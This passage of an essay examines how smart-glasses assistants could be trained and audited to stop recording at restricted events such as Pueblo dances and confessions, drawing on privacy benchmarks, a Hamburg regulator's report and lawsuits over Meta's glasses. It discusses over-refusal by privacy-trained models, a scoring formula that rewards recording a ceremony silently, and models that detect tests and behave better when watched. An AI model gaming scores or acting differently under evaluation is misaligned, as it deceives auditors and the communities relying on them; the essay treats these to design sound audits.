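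All three methods reduced leaks, but only the last did so without making the model withhold more of what the user needed. People's reasons therefore seem to help more than their votes alone. The trained model was still far from reliable. GPT-5.5, with no special training, neither leaked information nor withheld what the user needed in 63.2% of cases, or 70.7% with a prompt that stressed privacy.

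The preferences used to train an assistant about recording should come from the people the device records, but Tamber and colleagues' annotators judged messages about invented strangers. Wang and colleagues found in their survey on camera glasses that bystanders expected to be asked for consent more than wearers were willing to ask, so a company that polled only its customers would train its assistant to record too much. Even a poll of everyone would work better for a café than for a Pueblo, where a rule against recording a dance is not subject to a vote. If 599 people rated a recording of the dance, the few with any connection to the Pueblo would be outvoted.

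### Looking up the rule when it is needed

A model doesn't need to be trained on Isleta's rule if it can read the rule on arrival. Microsoft describes such a tool for text, called PrivacyChecker. It lists each flow of information in a planned message, judges whether to allow it, and can apply written guidelines such as "keep phone number private" without retraining the model. On PrivacyLens, PrivacyChecker cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.06% to 8.32%. When OpenAI's o3 worked with live email and other tools, the rate fell from 24.3% to 6.7% in workflows with two tools, but only from 28.6% to 16.7% in workflows with three.

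There is some evidence that lookup also works for video, since Rezaei and colleagues improved a model's answers about social norms by retrieving similar examples. Wang and Zhang's system, EgoVeil, similarly looks up the wearer's earlier decisions. A maker could put a community's rule in the same kind of memory and give it priority over the wearer's habits.

Looking up community rules also has practical advantages over training them into the model. If a Pueblo amends its order, every device can use the new text the next day. Rules stored in the model are harder to correct and may not last. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), ordinary further training on harmless, high-quality data can damage a model's respect for privacy norms while leaving its other safety behaviour intact. A company that tested only for safety might therefore miss the damage.

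An assistant has to recognise when it should look up the local rules on recording. Training could focus on that general habit, which is the same at a Pueblo, a court and a church, and leave the rules themselves to the communities. Location won't reliably trigger the lookup for confession, so the model would still need to recognise that a confession is taking place.

### From text to microphones and cameras

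Zhan and colleagues' experiment is the closest of these to live listening. They built 3,968 audio clips in which a main speaker talks and a bystander speaks in the background. Half of the 200 test clips used the acted scripts. The other half, like the training clips, mixed speech from recorded meetings. They told each model to listen only to the main speaker, then asked it about both people. The correct answer to any question about the bystander was "I don't know".

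Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "I don't know" to 59.2% of questions about bystanders. Training raised that rate from 31.5% to 96.1% in Step-Audio-2-mini, a smaller open model, which still answered about 94% of questions about the main speaker correctly. Without training, Llama-Omni 2 refused 87% of the bystander questions, but it said "I don't know" so readily that it answered only 32.9% of questions about the main speaker correctly.

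Training made the Step-Audio model better at overhearing bystanders as well as at keeping quiet about them. When nobody told it to ignore the bystander, it answered 81.0% of the questions about the bystander correctly, up from 54.7% before training, so the protection depended on the instruction. The clips were also all in English, with only one bystander in each.

*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies what a model should say when someone asks where a photo was taken. An exact answer is fine for a famous landmark but not for a private home. A version of Llama chose the right level of detail in 38.7% of its answers, but a simple formula applied to its internal state just before it answered identified the right level 58.4% of the time. Adding a written privacy policy to the prompt reduced answers that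 disclosed too much from 40.7% to 23.9%, but increased answers that disclosed too little from 20.6% to 40.7%. Fine-tuning raised the share of answers at the right level to 60.5%. Some of the failure therefore comes from the model not using information it already has, and training can improve that without new footage. The finding may not extend to a local rule the model has never encountered.

All these experiments give the model all the information and then test what it passes on. Isleta and the Church forbid the recording itself, so a model could record a whole confession, never mention it, and still do perfectly on every test above. None of the experiments trained a model to switch off a microphone, or to decide minute by minute whether to record through a long day in which almost nothing is restricted.

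### One scene, scored

Suppose a visitor arrives at Isleta on a feast day wearing glasses that take notes automatically. The glasses have made three useful notes that morning, including the time of her sister's flight. In the car park, the camera picks up people locking their phones in their cars and a notice against recording the dances. The assistant looks up the Pueblo's order, which forbids recording the ceremony. Drumming then begins in the plaza.

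The assistant responds well if it stops recording before the visitor reaches the plaza, tells her why, keeps the morning's notes, and stays off until she presses a button. If the glasses record the words of a song and an elder's remarks, that counts as a missed stop, whether or not they appear in the evening summary. To score needless stops, the maker needs a second scene with the same plaza and notice on an ordinary weekday. In this scene, a friend gives the visitor directions to a bakery, and the assistant makes a needless stop if it switches off and misses them.

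The table gives each response two scores. The first applies Lan and colleagues' formula to the summary. The second is based on what the device did, using the invented penalties from the earlier threshold example (1 for a needless stop and 50 for a missed one).

| Response | Score for the summary | Score for the action |
|---|---|---|
| Good stop | 3/3 − 0/2 = 1 | 0 |
| Missed stop, dance in the summary | 3/3 − 2/2 = 0 | −50 |
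| Missed stop, dance left out of the summary | 3/3 − 0/2 = 1 | −50 |
| Needless stop on a weekday | 3/4 − 0 = 0.75 | −1 |

The formula gives full marks to an assistant that records the ceremony without mentioning it. To train an assistant to stop recording, the developer has to score when the camera and microphone were on, which is easy in a simulation.

The mix of training scenes matters as much as the scores. Suppose half the scenes are restricted and the model can't tell them apart. Always stopping loses 0.5 points per scene on average and always recording loses 25, so training would teach the model to stop every time. But in the earlier example only one hour in 500 was restricted, so always stopping would lose about 1 point an hour and always recording would lose 0.1 (50/500). The maker would therefore have to include far more ordinary scenes in training or give them more weight. A community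 that refuses to have its ceremonies weighed against a visitor's notes would also reject the 50-point penalty for recording a restricted scene, but it would gain little from an assistant that stopped so often that people turned the feature off.

### Learning the wrong lesson

An assistant might learn to stop recording whenever a scene looks foreign or religious. If the restricted scenes in training all show drums, robes and incense, and the permitted ones show offices and birthday parties, those features are the easiest way to tell them apart. The assistant would then stop recording at a Sikh wedding whose hosts want it filmed, or at a girl's first communion that her parents are recording, and it would work badly in the homes of people from minority communities.

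Training for privacy often makes models too cautious, as the omissions in Tamber and colleagues' results show. Even a prompt can do this. In their tests, telling Claude Opus 4.7 to protect privacy cut its leaks from 34.1% to 22.8% but raised its omissions from 10.8% to 16.5%. Matched pairs of scenes are a good defence against this, because the drums appear in both and only the rule differs. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) uses paired cases, one appropriate and one not, to test how AI agents handle images, though it doesn't fully cover differences between cultures.

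The assistant might also learn one region's customs and apply them everywhere. Tamber and colleagues' annotators lived in more than 20 countries, but all were fluent in English, and the researchers warn that a model trained on their answers may give too little weight to other people's expectations. Only 5.1% of the scenarios involved religion. More annotators would help with national customs, but averaging their answers could still erase a rule that only a few thousand people follow.

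An assistant rewarded for obeying rules may obey any rule that someone claims to have. A landlord could tape up a notice reading "Sacred ceremony, no recording" before a tenant comes to document the mould. Training should therefore include false claims and reward the assistant for continuing to record. But an image of a notice doesn't show who had the right to post it, so the most a model can learn is to check who made the rule. It can do that only if the real authorities have published their rules somewhere it can look.

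## Can compliance be checked without keeping the recording?

Suppose a company tells the Pueblo of Isleta that its newly trained glasses stop recording before a dance begins. The Pueblo would want proof. The most direct proof would be footage from a feast day that stops as the drumming starts, but to get it, someone would have to bring a camera that is recording to the dance. An empty memory proves little, because the glasses could have recorded the whole dance and erased it that evening.

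Auditors can avoid much of this problem by staging events that nobody minds having recorded. At real events, they can log what the device did but not what it saw or heard.

### What an audit would measure

Imagine a staged 40-minute court hearing in which actors mention 20 invented facts. The assistant records the first 90 seconds, stops, and later restarts by mistake for two minutes. Afterwards, a volunteer wears the same assistant for ten ordinary days.

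| Measure | How the auditor calculates it | Result in this invented audit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of restricted minutes captured | Minutes of capture ÷ length of the event | 3.5 ÷ 40 = 8.75% |
| Time to stop | Seconds from the start of the event until the sensors are off | 90 seconds |
| Needless stops per day | Stops where recording was allowed ÷ days of ordinary wear | 14 ÷ 10 = 1.4 |
| What survives deletion | Planted facts still in transcripts, summaries or the assistant's memory ÷ facts planted | 2 ÷ 20 = 10% |

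The same delay can look very different on the first two measures. One minute of capture is less than 2% of an hour-long dance but 20% of a five-minute confession, and may include its most sensitive part. An auditor should therefore report each kind of setting separately, and give the slowest stop as well as the typical one. Trials in which the assistant never stops have no stopping time, but leaving them out would make the average look better than it should.

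The audit should report sensing and storage separately, because an assistant that stops saving notes but keeps its microphone on would do well on storage and badly on sensing.

### Staged settings and paired scenes

To stage a test, the auditor writes a script and hires actors who agree to be recorded. Some wear ordinary devices bought from a shop. The auditor films the room with separate equipment to establish exactly when the restricted event begins and what people say, then compares this footage with what the devices captured. The test does produce a full recording, but only of a scripted event.

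Staging an event works for a court hearing or a closed business meeting, but staging a confession or a Pueblo dance raises the same objections as it does in training. An auditor could instead invent a society with its own rule against recording and post the rule at the door. That would show whether the assistant obeys a rule it can read, but not whether it would recognise a real ceremony.

Paired scenes can help an auditor work out why an assistant stopped. Actors perform the same script twice in the same room, and the auditor changes one cue, such as the notice on the door. If the assistant stops only when the notice is there, it probably stopped because of the notice. If it stops both times, it may be reacting to something else, such as the actors' robes. Wang and colleagues did something similar in their robot test, but they changed the images and the background sound together, so we can't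 tell from a correct answer which one the model relied on. To find out, an auditor has to change one at a time, and should also vary which version comes first.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Before counting failures, the auditor needs to set a limit, for example that any stop later than ten seconds is a missed stop. Suppose the assistant's true chance of a missed stop is p in each trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without one is

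(1 − p)^n

For 95% confidence, the auditor finds the value of p at which a perfect run would have only a 5% chance of happening. With 300 trials,

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1%. A perfect score in 300 trials is therefore still compatible with one missed stop in every hundred restricted settings. If a million wearers each entered one such setting a month, that would be 10,000 missed stops a month.

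If an auditor sees no failures in n trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% at that confidence level therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. In 300 trials, one failure would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and repeats of one scene usually aren't. Suppose the auditor stages 30 scenes ten times each, and the assistant always does the same thing in the same scene. The 300 trials then contain only as much information as 30, and a perfect score is still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 9.5%. Staging more scenes, with different rooms, voices and weather, is better than repeating a few.

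To avoid the expense of staging thousands of hearings, an auditor can record the sensor data once, with the actors' consent, and feed it to each new version of the software. *From Seeing to Acting*, a survey of research on smart glasses (Zhang, Chen and Liu, 2026), includes this kind of replay in a ladder of evidence that runs from product documents and laboratory tests to long-term field studies and audits. The ladder also includes fault injection, which means deliberately breaking something. For example, an auditor could cut the network connection just as the hearing begins, to see whether an assistant that can't look up the rule keeps recording. Replay tests the software's decision but not whether the microphone actually switched off.

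Zhang and colleagues treat a capability as a claim about specific hardware, conditions, and software version. By that standard, a clean result is no longer valid after the next software update unless the auditor repeats the tests.

### Models that recognise a test

AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. A staged hearing contains many hints that it is a test, such as actors who never interrupt each other, so its results may make the assistant look more compliant than it is. The planted facts must be unusual enough for the auditor to search for them, but if a witness mentions a cousin with a rare name and an unusual job, the model may detect that the detail was invented.

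A company can also design its product to cheat tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Auditors of ambient assistants should likewise test shop-bought devices with ordinary accounts, so that the maker can't tell which devices are being tested, and compare the results with those from the laboratory.

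### What investigators could see from outside

*Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 53-page report on Meta's glasses, dated 10 September, by Hamburg's data protection authority. The investigators took apart a pair of the 2023 model, intercepted the companion phone app's traffic, examined the files the app stored, and asked Meta for the data it had logged.

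Researchers couldn't read the glasses' memory chip, because it had no accessible contacts and didn't fit standard adapters. Encryption hid most of the traffic between the app and Meta's servers, but the researchers decrypted one channel, which carried diagnostic data such as the device's model and a persistent identifier.

An auditor can still see when a device sends encrypted data and roughly how much. If an assistant reports that it has stopped recording but uploads several megabytes during a staged hearing, the auditor has good reason to be suspicious. But this check only works well for sound and images. Ten minutes of speech take up more than a megabyte as compressed audio but only about nine kilobytes as text, which would be easy to miss among routine messages. The device could also delay the upload until the evening.

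The Hamburg investigators also tested the wake phrase, "Hey Meta". False activations were rare and came from similar words such as "metamorphosis". But Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* describes a proposed class action in which a user alleges that his glasses recorded several conversations when he hadn't said the trigger words. Both could be accurate, because a fault that is rare in laboratory tests of one pair can still affect many people when a company sells millions.

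Outsiders can repeat a test only if they know how the auditor did it. Nicolaus (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*, points out that the Hamburg report doesn't specify the distances and angles from which the investigators judged the recording light. These details matter because the Hamburg authority found the light hard to notice in many conditions, while the Federal Network Agency, which can ban disguised recording devices, considers it clearly visible, according to Reuter (2026) in *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*. If the distances, angles and light levels were published, anyone with a pair of the glasses could repeat the test and help settle the disagreement.

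### Logs that hold the decision but not the content

The Hamburg investigators found a log in the app's storage that is close to what an auditor needs. It recorded the time of every voice command and the assistant's state, such as "LISTENING", "PROCESSING" or "INACTIVE". But it also kept the text that the assistant had read aloud to the wearer, so an auditor would see some of the content an audit is supposed to avoid.

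A better log would record only when each sensor turned on or off, a code for the reason, and the software version. Each entry would contain a hash of the previous entry, a short number computed from that entry's contents. If someone changed or removed an entry, the numbers would no longer match. The device could regularly send the latest hash to an outside organisation, so that nobody could rewrite the whole log undetected.

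Nobody can identify a missed stop from such a log alone. If the glasses failed to recognise the dance, the log shows only that the camera was on that afternoon. Somebody who knows when the dance took place has to compare the times, and at Isleta that could be the Pueblo itself. Visitors who agreed could show their logs as they left, and the Pueblo could work out how many minutes of the dance each device had captured. It wouldn't need any footage or have to tell the maker when the dance began. The visitors who volunteered would probably be the more careful ones, though, so the results might make compliance look better than it is.

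Even a log without content could reveal that a confession took place or where a shrine is, as a beacon or a map could. The log should therefore leave out the place, use the same code for every community rule, and stay on the device unless the wearer chooses to share it.

### A signed statement from the chip

A dishonest maker could write software that records a ceremony and logs that it didn't. Hardware attestation makes this harder by having the device's chip sign a statement of what software it is running. In a typical design, it works like this:

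1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip, where ordinary software can't read it.
2. When the device starts, the chip computes a hash of each program before running it.
3. The auditor sends the device a random number, so that it can't reply with an old statement.
4. The chip signs the number together with the hashes.
5. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the version that experts have inspected.

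If everything matches, the visitor's watch is running the same software that the auditor tested. A match doesn't show that the software recognises a dance reliably, and it gives little assurance if no one outside the company has examined the code. The check also doesn't detect physical changes, such as an owner drilling out the recording light.

Dormant features further complicate checking. The Hamburg investigators found database tables in Meta's app with names such as "face_group", which suggest face recognition. All were empty, and tests didn't confirm that the feature was running. A company may be able to switch on a dormant feature from its servers without changing the program on the device or its hash. The signed statement would therefore have to cover the settings as well as the program.

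A compliance check would also have to cover the company's servers, where much of the processing takes place. Meta plans private AI processing for its glasses, according to IBTimes UK's *New Meta Glasses Pitch an 'Enhanced Privacy Platform'* (2026). This could help if Meta lets outsiders verify what its servers run, but copies of the data could still be sent elsewhere even if a server handles one request privately.

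### Trying to get deleted facts back

Deletion tests use the planted facts. For example, an actor mentions that her brother is moving to Leeds in March, and the assistant records it. The auditor then deletes the conversation as a customer would, waits until any promised deletion period has passed, and searches for any mention of the brother in the transcripts, the summaries, the app's files and the data the company supplies on request.

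The assistant's memory needs a different test, because it may have stored a conclusion rather than the words. The auditor should ask about the brother directly, and also ask questions that the fact would help answer, such as who the wearer could visit in the north of England. The auditor should then ask the same questions on a second account that was never exposed to the conversation, to measure how often the assistant guesses correctly without it.

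If the assistant mentions the fact, the deletion has failed. If it doesn't, that doesn't prove the deletion worked, because the assistant may be declining to mention the fact or a backup may still hold a copy. Training is even harder to check. If a company has trained a model on the conversation, the model may retain traces of it after the company deletes the file, and those traces may appear only in response to a question the auditor didn't think to ask.

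### The lawsuit over contractors in Kenya

Allegations about Meta's glasses show why an audit has to cover what happens to data after it leaves the device. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported that workers at Sama, a contractor in Kenya, had reviewed intimate footage from the glasses while labelling it for AI development. On 4 March two buyers sued Meta and its partner Luxottica in a California federal court (*Bartone v. Meta*), alleging that slogans such as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" misled customers about who could see their recordings.

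*Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes one incident alleged in the complaint. A man put his glasses on a bedside table and left the room. His partner then came in and changed her clothes, unaware that the glasses were still recording. The footage allegedly went to workers in Kenya for labelling.

Hong (2026) reports in *‘Feeding the beast’* that the plaintiffs amended their complaint on 31 August to include bystanders. They argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed hasn't agreed to have strangers overseas inspect the footage. Meta disputes the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Meta says that footage stays on the user's device unless the user shares it, that the company may review what people share with its AI, and that it filters this material to help remove identifying information.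 Sama has said it isn't aware of any work in which its staff review sexual content or in which faces consistently remain unblurred.

If the allegation about the bedside table is true, an audit of the glasses alone might have found nothing wrong. As Barnes & Thornburg points out, the device didn't malfunction. The firm advises companies to map everything that happens to their data, including storage, training, review by people, access by contractors and deletion. To test that map, an auditor could have two actors film a harmless bedroom scene and share it with the AI as a customer might, then check who opened the file, whether the software blurred the actors' faces, and when each copy was deleted.

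The auditor can't do this from outside, because the evidence is in the records of the company and its contractors. The auditor should also interview the reviewers, since these allegations came to light through workers' accounts, not a technical inspection. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*, Meta ended its agreement with Sama after the workers spoke to journalists, and 1,108 workers received six days' notice. Whatever Meta's reasons were, reviewers elsewhere may now hesitate to talk unless an audit protects their names and jobs.

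An audit should report where the data went, even if the company had a legal right to send it there. The Hamburg authority concluded that EU law generally doesn't allow Meta to train AI on glasses conversations that include other people's faces or voices. But *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that EU member states now back changes that would explicitly recognise a company's "legitimate interest" as a basis for AI training and remove people's unconditional right to object. If they became law, an audit that reported only whether the training was lawful could change its finding from unlawful to lawful, even though the same footage was still being sent to the same place.

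### Who should do the checking

The maker can test most thoroughly because it has the source code, the server records and the contracts with reviewers, and it can run thousands of replayed trials before every update. It should run these tests anyway, but it profits from good results and can choose which ones to publish.

A regulator has less reason to judge the product favourably and may be able to demand documents or impose penalties. Hamburg's work shows that a regulator can learn a lot from a shop-bought pair of glasses, though much remains hidden without the maker's help. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), Meta has committed to a voluntary scheme under which the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, will monitor Meta's AI agent, Muse. That could give the ICO an early view of problems, but the scheme doesn't cover the glasses, and Meta could presumably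 withdraw. Another limit is that data protection authorities enforce data protection law, which may not cover a sketch of a dance.

An independent evaluator, such as a university laboratory or a specialist non-profit, could apply the same tests to Apple, Meta and Amazon and publish a comparison. It would need each company's cooperation to inspect servers and contractors, and a company could use that to influence the report. The evaluator should secure the right to publish before it starts, and shouldn't depend on any company it tests for most of its income.

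The community knows when its ceremony began and which moments matter most, and its authority over data about itself gives it a claim to decide what an auditor may collect. But few Pueblos or parishes have engineers who can check a chip's signature, and making communities pay for that work would unfairly favor the companies.

The best arrangement is probably for an independent evaluator to run the technical tests, a regulator to compel access to servers and contractors, and each community to decide whether and how anyone checks devices at its own events. Device makers would pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depended on one company's approval. If a Pueblo refused to take part, the evaluator could still report how the devices behaved in staged hearings, but no company could honestly claim to have shown that its devices stop recording at that Pueblo's dances.
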